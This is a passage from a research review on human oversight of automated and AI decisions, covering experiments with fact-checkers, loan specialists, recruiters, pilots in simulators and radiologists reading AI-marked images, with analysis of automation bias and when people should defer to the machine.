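In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, with web search. They applied the original estimate of V to each model's probabilities for the same 5,000 statements, without running a new experiment with people.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
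| Accuracy when the AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy when people decide everything and see exact probabilities | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI decides the clearer cases and people see exact probabilities for the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide under the last policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Having a person decide every case was slightly better than full automation with GPT-4o, but it would be 3.4 points worse with Sol. Under the best policy, people would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but they would add less than half a point to overall accuracy because most of those statements are near the edge of the range where people do better than the AI.

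The estimate may still overstate how well people would do. It assumes that they would do as well on statements that leave Sol unsure as they did on those that left GPT-4o unsure. But GPT-4o could not search the web, so a person with a search engine could often find something it had missed. If Sol has searched the web and is still unsure, the statement is probably hard for a person too.

Errors in the database also make the figures less certain. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which Sol's answer differed from the database's, and found the database's answer wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. If the same proportion held for all such statements, Sol's true error rate would be closer to 5% than 14%. Some of the statements that the policy sends to people may have no clear answer.

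### Loan specialists who did better with less detail

The fact-checking results favour exact probabilities, or at least do not count against them. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found that lending decisions improved when the system withheld the exact figure. They recruited 149 loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or deny applications from a lender's records. Specialists earned 10 cents each time they approved an applicant who had repaid on time or denied one who had not.

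Each specialist judged ten applications without AI and ten with the AI's probability of repayment. They judged another 30 with a yes-or-no signal showing whether that probability was above a threshold, which was 30% for ten applications, 50% for ten and 70% for ten.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Exact probability | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
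| Whether the probability was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 66.6% |
| AI alone | 82% |

The signal at 50% amounts to a verdict, because "yes" means the applicant will probably repay. It beat the exact probability by 4 points, or by 2.9 points after Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for differences between the applications. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with it, taking 42.6 seconds per application. The exact probability was not significantly better than no AI.

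Specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. A specialist inclined to deny a loan might change their mind if the AI put the chance of repayment at 95%, but not if it put it at 55%. The yes-or-no signal doesn't distinguish these two cases, so specialists treat both as fairly strong recommendations. This makes the weak recommendations more persuasive, while the strong ones are usually still persuasive enough. In the experiment, specialists tended to follow the signal at 50% unless their own estimate of the chance of repayment was below about 40% or above about 90%.

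The threshold has to match the decision. At a threshold of 70%, an applicant with a 65% chance of repaying gets a "no", although approving the loan would be the better choice. Decisions made with signals at 30% and 70% were about as good as those made without AI, so simplifying the display was not enough by itself.

None of the displays brought specialists close to the AI's accuracy of 82%. The AI had all the information in the application, and the specialists' opinions added nothing about repayment, so the specialists would have done best by always following the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that a person must make the final decision, partly because lenders remain legally liable. Their results show how to persuade people to follow a better-informed system, which is different from helping them catch its errors.

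When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered specialists a choice, 69 chose the exact probability, 45 chose a simpler yes-or-no signal and 35 chose no AI.

### Recruiters who did better with a less accurate AI

A more accurate AI can also make people less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he could check each decision against a real score.

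Recruiters received either no AI help or recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and their instructions stated the AI's accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each one. The main results cover the other 32 applications and include only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

Recruiters with the 75% AI made more accurate assessments than those with the 85% AI. They also spent more time on each application, clicked on more of its contents and followed the AI less often. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a person can either make an effort and be certain of the right answer or follow the machine. A better machine gives the person less reason to make the effort, so the final decisions can get worse as the machine improves, until it is nearly perfect.

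The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Dell'Acqua measured accuracy both by whether the recruiter's decision was correct and on a ten-point scale that also reflected the recruiter's confidence. Recruiters with the 75% AI did better on both measures, but the difference was statistically significant only on the ten-point scale. Part of their advantage may therefore be in how confident they were rather than in whom they chose to interview.

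Recruiters with the perfect AI did best, although they sometimes overrode it. Recruiters with either imperfect AI also did better than those with no AI. Ethan Mollick gets this wrong in his book *Co-Intelligence*. In a passage quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), he writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all".

Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the 75% AI. They were more likely to think for themselves, which helped when the AI was often wrong. With the perfect AI, they did worse than less experienced recruiters. A display that keeps reviewers alert may therefore not help much if they don't know enough to correct the AI.

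### Why the experiments point in different directions

The results probably differed partly because only the fact-checkers had information that the AI lacked. They could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so they could tell from an exact probability near 50% that their own research was worth relying on. The loan specialists had nothing to add to the AI's assessment, so an exact probability mostly gave them more opportunities to overrule it.

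A calculation by Agarwal and colleagues supports this explanation. They found that if the goal were to make their fact-checkers follow the AI, rather than to make them accurate, the best policy would be a two-way signal like the one that worked best for the loan specialists. When people have no extra information, the two goals are the same, because people are then most accurate if they follow the AI.

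How much people's effort falls also matters. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent an average of 8% less time per statement when the probabilities were shown than when they were hidden. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40%, according to Agarwal and colleagues. A large enough fall can outweigh the value of better information, giving V the kind of bulge that favours withholding some of that information.

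These explanations are plausible but unproven. The experiments also differed in their tasks, pay and participants' experience, and no one has isolated the effect of either the person's extra information or the loss of effort. Dell'Acqua changed the AI's accuracy instead of hiding part of a good AI's assessment, so his experiment is a less direct test of disclosure.

There are theoretical limits to what a simpler signal can achieve. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) studies how to design information for people who update their beliefs with bias, with AI-assisted lending as one application. It proves that redesigning information does least to overcome bias in the decisions where information would be most valuable to an unbiased person.

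### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI's assessment can also mislead people who don't realise that it uses evidence they have already considered. Suppose a loan officer starts with even odds that an applicant will repay, then raises the chance to 75% because of a good credit score. The AI also gives 75%, based on the same score. This adds no new evidence, so the officer should stay at 75%. An officer who treats the AI as an independent source would multiply odds of 3 to 1 by another 3 to 1, get 9 to 1, and become 90% sure. This mistake is called correlation neglect.

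*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a person combines their own estimate of an unknown quantity with an AI's. Each has a set of equally informative clues about the quantity, and some clues are in both sets. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how precise each estimate is, but combines the two as if they were based on entirely different clues.

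If the overlap is less than half, seeing the AI's estimate always helps. If it is more than half, a strong enough AI helps, but a weak one makes the person less accurate than they would be alone. The table applies the model's formulas to an overlap of two-thirds. The figures are average squared errors, scaled so that a person with no clues has an error of 1. The person in the example has an error of 0.50 when working alone.

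| Number of clues the AI has | AI alone | Person with AI, counting shared clues twice | Person with AI, allowing for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many as the person | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| As many as the person | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 times as many as the person | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the AI's estimate contains useful information but still makes the person's judgment slightly worse. In the second, the person and the AI together do better than either alone, despite the double counting. In the last row, the AI has all the person's clues and more, so the person can only match it or do worse. The loan specialists were in a similar position. In this example, if the overlap is above 75%, the person and the AI together can never do better than the better of the two alone.

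Amin and colleagues have not tested the model on people or measured the overlap in a real workplace. The experiments offer little evidence that double counting explains the results. The fact-checkers' unaided judgments were only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones, so there was probably little shared information to count twice. Dreyfuss and Hoong gave their loan specialists a separate test of correlation neglect, but the results did not predict who would benefit from the yes-or-no signal, and a tendency to give AI too little weight was a better predictor.

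If double counting turns out to be common, there are remedies besides hiding the AI's assessment. Amin and colleagues suggest training people to recognise shared evidence, designing displays that separate new information from what the person already has, and training AI systems to predict what people miss. For a loan officer, the display could show that the AI's 75% came from the credit score, so the officer would know not to count the score again.

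## Simulator experiments on how much a machine should work out for its operator

Long before language models, researchers who studied cockpits and control rooms faced a similar question about whether a machine should only describe the situation to its operator or also recommend what to do. In the four-stage scheme, a machine that only describes the situation stops at analysing information, while one that makes recommendations goes on to selecting an action. Researchers compared the two in simulators, where they could make the machine fail on purpose and watch what the operator did.

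### Three ways to plan a detour

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute aircraft around bad weather on four simulated flights. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also enter how much turbulence and rain they would accept and have the computer find the shortest route within those limits. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

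On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer proposed a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it chose a route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received the proposal chose that route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for routes and one of the ten who drew their own.

Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in an earlier report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the counts were only four pilots and one. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

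Nine of the ten pilots who automatically received the computer's proposal still worked out routes in more than one direction. Several rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, saw no other option and went back to the computer's route. One of them later said he would have preferred the western route. For this reason, Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" a shallow label that explains little about how the display affected the pilots' thinking.

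On the first flight, pilots who drew their own routes had to choose each leg separately. One of the shorter legs passed close to the forecast storm. Pilots had to zoom in to choose it, and many then considered that the forecast might be wrong. Six of these ten pilots flew a wider detour. Of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer, 18 accepted its shorter route, usually after looking only at the national map. Both routes were reasonable, but drawing a route made pilots look closely at the one place where the forecast mattered, while checking a finished route did not.

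Drawing routes by hand also had drawbacks. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who did so went south around a storm, which took about 8 minutes longer and used 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots in this group had not looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes, 19 went north. On the third flight, one pilot who drew his own route went all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than necessary.

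Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call a system brittle if it can fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. They note that the usual safeguard is to keep a person in the loop. The flight-planning experiment shows that this safeguard can be weak, because the system's proposal can influence the person meant to catch its mistakes.

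### Describing the problem or recommending an action

All the pilots in that experiment could see the same weather data, and the designs differed in how the computer produced routes. In a more direct comparison, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that recommended a response.

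Pilots with either display handled the icing better than pilots with no aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information hurt performance particularly badly with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

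In two experiments on military tasks, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information. Crocoll and Coury (1990) studied aircraft identification, and Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied simulated command decisions in which people matched their own units to enemy targets.

This is probably because a status display leaves the operator to decide what to do. A pilot who reads that ice is forming in a particular place has to work out how to respond, and may notice while doing so that the reading doesn't fit how the aircraft is behaving. If the display gives an instruction instead, the pilot can carry it out without this step.

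The pattern has exceptions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested 30 people on a control task, automating different parts of it. When the machine chose among the options, people had a lower workload and understood the situation better, though performance improved only slightly. People recovered less well from failures when the machine carried out the chosen actions. When people and the machine generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either generated them alone.

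### Missed events and wrongly followed instructions

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong instruction from the machine even though other information contradicts it, whether or not the operator has checked that information.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both in a simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and which button to press.

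The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Students who had the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (of 88) | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6) | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | Not applicable | 3.92 |
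| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The aid raised overall accuracy by 5 points, even though students with it missed about 13 times as many of the events it failed to announce as students without it. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, participants without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of all 100 events together.

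Misplaced trust does not fully explain the errors. Students underestimated the aid's reliability, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events and gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when both figures were 94%. They still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions.

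The effort of checking may not explain much either, since the gauges were on the same screen as the instructions and checking took only a glance. But the tracking task ran continuously, so even a glance took attention away from it, and the students had little to lose from a wrong answer.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, others learned that they must, and some also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

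The second crew member, the order to check and the word "Verify" made no significant difference. Only teaching people about the two errors helped, reducing the wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce missed events. These results suggest that a standing reminder to check the output may not make people check it, and that a second reviewer may add less protection than expected if both see the same advice. In this experiment, though, the second person was also busy with multiplication problems.

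Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, however, and more careful pilots may feel more accountable.

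Some of the pilots also reported remembering confirming signals that had not been there. A reviewer's claim to have checked something is therefore weak evidence that they did.

### How reliable an alert must be

By Skitka's figures, the aid raised accuracy by about 13 points on events it got right and lowered it by about 51 points on events it got wrong. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if it failed on fewer than about one event in five. This estimate assumes that people would rely on a worse aid just as much and that its failures would still be evenly split between silence and wrong instructions.

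In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments and estimated that diagnostic aids break even at a reliability of about 70%. Below that, people did worse with the aid than without it. The figure is a rough guide, because the break-even point must depend on how well people do alone. In Skitka's experiment, students working without the aid caught 97% of the events that it failed to announce, so an unreliable aid could make their performance much worse. It can do less damage to people who would have missed most of the errors anyway.

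Equally reliable aids can also differ in how often they raise false alarms and how often they miss events. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid, and that their performance deteriorated significantly when the aid was imperfect. Performance tended to be worse when the aid missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, but the difference was marginal.

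An alert can also cause people to miss things it was never designed to detect. In 2003 experiments by Yeh, Merlo, Wickens and Brandenburg, people searched terrain for targets, and a display pointed out some of them. The cues helped people find those targets but drew their attention away from others. The search model in an earlier section showed that reviewers should spend less time on unflagged outputs than on flagged ones, but should not ignore them. These experiments suggest that people may shift too much attention to flagged items without deciding to.

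### Combining 18 experiments

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It used rankings because the experiments covered different tasks and measured performance in different ways, and few reported effect sizes.

The researchers ranked the designs within each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by results. In the ranking by results, they counted two designs as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

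Suppose an experiment compares three designs, and operators do significantly better with the most automated one than with the other two, which are tied. Tau is then 0.82, whether the best design saved a second or an hour, because rankings ignore the size of a difference. A small experiment that finds no significant differences scores 0, even if a larger one would have found some.

The table shows the average tau for four outcomes.

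| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, but not significantly |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |

Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The more a machine does, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it stops. Researchers call this overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

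The results behind the average varied widely. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that more automation made it worse, while four found little or no such effect. Two experiments found that workload increased strongly with more automation. The meta-analysis did not find a safe middle level of automation, since each increase appeared to add some risk.

The result most relevant to pre-interpretation comes from six of the experiments, in which some designs selected an action for the operator and others went no further than analysing information. The average tau in these experiments was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, both much further from zero than in the full set. The meta-analysis concludes that operators become much more vulnerable to failures once the machine chooses actions for them, and recommends keeping people involved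 in decisions where recovery from failure matters.

The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1, and both teams shared members with the meta-analysis team. The meta-analysis team also looked for the boundary only after seeing the main results. Experiments on wrong advice, such as Sarter and Schroeder's, support the boundary better because they compared its two sides directly.

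### The dispute over complex work

Jamieson and Skraaning, who also doubt stage models, argue that the meta-analysis can't guide the design of complex systems. Most of the 18 experiments tested students on laboratory tasks they could learn in a few hours. Only four used other participants, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

Jamieson and Skraaning examined these four experiments separately and added one of their own, in which licensed nuclear plant operators used different levels of automated procedures in a full-scale simulator. Of the five experiments, only Sarter and Schroeder's showed better routine performance with more automation. One showed worse performance and three showed no effect. In the nuclear simulator, more automation improved the operators' situation awareness, the opposite of the average result in the meta-analysis.

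They also point out that some practitioners have tried levels of automation and given up on them. Several airlines wrote policies that arranged cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy, then dropped the hierarchy because pilots switch features on and off in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

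In 2020, after the nuclear results had appeared in full, Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning's table supports part of this reply. The nuclear experiment has no entry for performance after a breakdown. Only one of the five experiments has one, a study of air traffic controllers that found no effect of automation on any outcome. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that more automation doesn't reliably help professionals in routine work, but it contains very little evidence about what happens when the automation fails.

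The meta-analysis also leaves out relevant evidence from Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, which it includes. When the advice was wrong, pilots who received it did worse than unaided pilots, especially with the command display. The meta-analysis omits this result from performance after failure because it counted only complete breakdowns as failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning are probably right that a single scale of automation can't predict how professionals will perform in a control room. The narrower finding that wrong advice can mislead professionals has stronger support, because several experiments with pilots have found it. Whether recommendations mislead them more than descriptions do is less certain, since the clearest evidence from professionals is one experiment with nine pilots per display.

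### Applying simulator results to text review

Simulators are useful for studying review because researchers script the failures. They know exactly when the machine is wrong and can give the same events to people with and without help. Workplace studies usually can't do this, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed.

But most errors in text are harder to notice than a breakdown in a simulator. An operator knows when an autopilot has disconnected and has to take over, while a fact-checker's wrong verdict looks like all its others. The simulator results closest to text review are therefore those on wrong advice and missed events, rather than the tau of −0.34 for performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysis counted both kinds of error as signs of poor situation awareness and combined them with direct tests of what operators knew, so it provides no separate estimate of over-reliance.

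The boundary between analysis and action also falls in a different place for reviewers than for pilots. A pilot with a status display has not yet seen a recommendation, but a reviewer normally starts with the system's finished answer to a question, so removing the verdict from the display doesn't put the reviewer in the pilot's position. A closer equivalent would be to show the sources first and ask the reviewer to answer the question before seeing the system's answer. Layton and colleagues' results suggest that this might raise doubts that checking a finished answer would not, but also require more work and lead to some worse answers.

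The size of an effect in a simulator is a poor estimate of its size in text review, because checking is easier in the simulator in some ways and harder in others. Skitka's students had instruments that were always right and always in view, while someone reviewing text may have to find a source and decide whether to believe it. But the students also had to keep steering, and a gauge left its red zone after 10 seconds if nobody responded, whereas a text reviewer can reread a paragraph. Experiments with language-model explanations have still found a similar pattern, with explanations helping when the AI is right and doing harm when it is wrong.

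Scripted failures are also far more frequent than many real ones. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes, often enough for an attentive student to learn to doubt it. A reviewer may see hundreds of sound outputs between serious errors, and an hour in a simulator can't show how months of such work affect a person's habit of checking.

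## Marks and scores on medical images

Medical screening lets researchers learn about a machine's real failures, rather than ones scripted in a simulator, because a cancer that a radiologist overlooks usually comes to light later, when it causes symptoms or shows up on the next scan. Radiologists have also worked with machine-made marks since the late 1990s, which gives medicine the longest record of experts reviewing a machine's findings.

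The evidence comes from reader studies and outcome studies. In a reader study, radiologists interpret old images for which the researchers already know the right answer. An outcome study follows real patients and counts the cancers that doctors found and missed. Both measure sensitivity, the share of cancers that doctors find, and specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear.

### Early computer-aided detection

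In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms (breast X-rays). The software marked places that looked suspicious. Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram first, then turn on the marks and recheck those places. Used this way, the marks could add findings but not remove any.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what readers miss when a mark is absent. They gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms with the software's marks. Half of the sets showed cancer, and the software had failed to mark an unusually large number of these cancers correctly. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the software.

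Readers with the software found fewer cancers overall than readers without it, and the gap was widest for cancers the software failed to mark. Readers with the software found 21% of these, compared with 46% for readers without it. The researchers recruited the group without the software later, to explain the first group's results, so differences between the two groups may account for part of the gap.

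Two large studies then examined whether the software improved screening in practice. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) analysed about 429,000 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study.

| | Before adopting the software | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
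| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |

Neither the number of cancers found nor sensitivity changed significantly. Specificity fell significantly, with about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies increased by about a fifth.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison with digital mammograms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Across about 626,000 mammograms, radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with and without the software. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both ways, sensitivity was significantly lower with the software.

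Neither team assigned the software at random, so other differences between facilities or periods could have hidden a small benefit, but a large one would have been hard to miss in samples of this size. Those systems have since been replaced by neural networks that learn from large collections of images and are much more accurate. The old results are therefore a poor guide to how many cancers today's software can find, though the way readers respond to a missing mark may have changed less.

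### Wrong scores and missing marks

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
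|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to be correct.

The radiologists never rated the mammograms without help, so the gap between the columns does not measure over-reliance. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging also reported the lack of unaided ratings as a limitation. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate. Requiring an exact match is also strict, because some neighbouring BI-RADS ratings lead to the same care.

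In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme judged 60 cases without AI, then judged the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The AI marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. The researchers chose cases on which it often failed, including 14 cancers that it left unmarked and 14 healthy women whose images it marked.

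On the unmarked cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Alberdi and colleagues got a similar result with much older software. But the readers did better with AI on the healthy women with false marks, where median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one example in which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did after seeing three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured them.

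A simpler explanation for both changes could be that readers became less willing to call women back for more tests, which would make them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Every reader worked without AI first, so familiarity with the cases or the test could have contributed to this shift. Eye-tracking offers only weak support for the idea that readers searched less carefully. On the unmarked cancers, the rate at which their eyes settled on a new point fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, a small change compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity.

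False marks seem to mislead inexperienced readers most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans, some of which had false AI marks. The table shows how often readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable.

| Readers' experience | Without AI | With false AI marks |
|---|---|---|
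| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but the contrast with Taib and colleagues' experienced readers makes sense. An expert can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but when a mark is missing, even an expert has to search the whole image to find the abnormality.

AI support can improve readers' accuracy overall even though its wrong marks do harm. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers judged 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, and were more accurate on average with AI support than without it. Taib and colleagues filled their test with AI errors, so it measures the harm from those errors, not the average effect of the software.

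### Showing advice before or after the reader's own judgment

If marks discourage searching, one remedy is to hide them until the reader has reached a judgment. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others had to record a provisional answer first.

Readers who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad. They also found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer.

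Answering first did not make the task take longer, which is encouraging for using this design at work, but with only 19 readers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in time. Its other results fit those of Buçinca and colleagues, whose designs also reduced over-reliance without improving average accuracy.

### Probabilities and patient histories

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied AI output shown as probabilities instead of marks. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various conditions. Each radiologist worked with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added.

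The history could include the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. This information can change how a radiologist reads an image. For example, a cloudy area on the lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but without a cough, blood from a cancer becomes more likely.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of each judgment by how closely it matched the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

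Seeing the AI's probabilities still did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. The probabilities did influence them, shrinking the gap between their estimates and the AI's by about 18%. The radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the probabilities. Clinical history did help, reducing the average gap between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4%.

AI had almost no effect on average because it helped on some cases and did harm on others. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when it was uncertain. They also improved when they had been unsure, and got worse when they had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition. Paying radiologists for accuracy did not significantly change these results.

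### Two mistakes in using the AI's probability

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how radiologists revise their estimates:

log odds after seeing the AI = d × (log odds before) + b × (log strength of the AI's evidence)

The odds are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that they don't. The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which it should multiply those odds. Someone who combined the information perfectly would have a weight of 1 on both the AI's evidence (b) and their own judgment (d), and would count only what the AI's evidence adds to their own. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own judgment.

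The radiologists' second mistake was treating the AI's probability as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This is a general form of the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues modelled. The fact-checking experiment showed little sign of it, but a radiologist and an AI reading the same image share more information than the fact-checkers and their AI did.

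This can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow on the X-ray and puts the chance at 50%. The AI has taken account of everything the radiologist noticed, including the shadow, and gives a calibrated 30%. The radiologist should therefore come down to 30%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence will go up, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. The radiologist's estimate will rise to 79% at full weight, or to 59% with b at 0.26.

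In this case, giving the AI too little weight limits the error from counting the shadow twice. Training that only persuaded radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make such errors larger.

The table groups the radiologists' assessments by what would happen if they treated the AI's probability as independent evidence. The last column gives the measured change, in percentage points, in the gap between their estimates and the specialists' verdict.

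| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Change in gap with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, strength not exaggerated | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| Right direction, strength exaggerated | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 |

The large improvement in the first group and the smaller losses in the other two almost cancel out. This fits the double-counting explanation, and the model that included double-counting matched the data much better than the alternatives. However, the researchers had not registered the test of these models in advance.

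They then calculated who should decide each case. For one common finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy usually left the case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see the AI's probability. Even when missing the condition was extremely harmful, radiologists took part in only 51% of cases, mostly without AI. The fact-checking experiment led to a similar division of labour.

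This conclusion may not extend to marks. A list of probabilities doesn't show where on the X-ray the problem is, so the radiologist can't check the spot. The AI was also an academic system from 2019, and a stronger one would probably change which cases people should decide.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested scores, marks and routing on real patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported or standard screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe.

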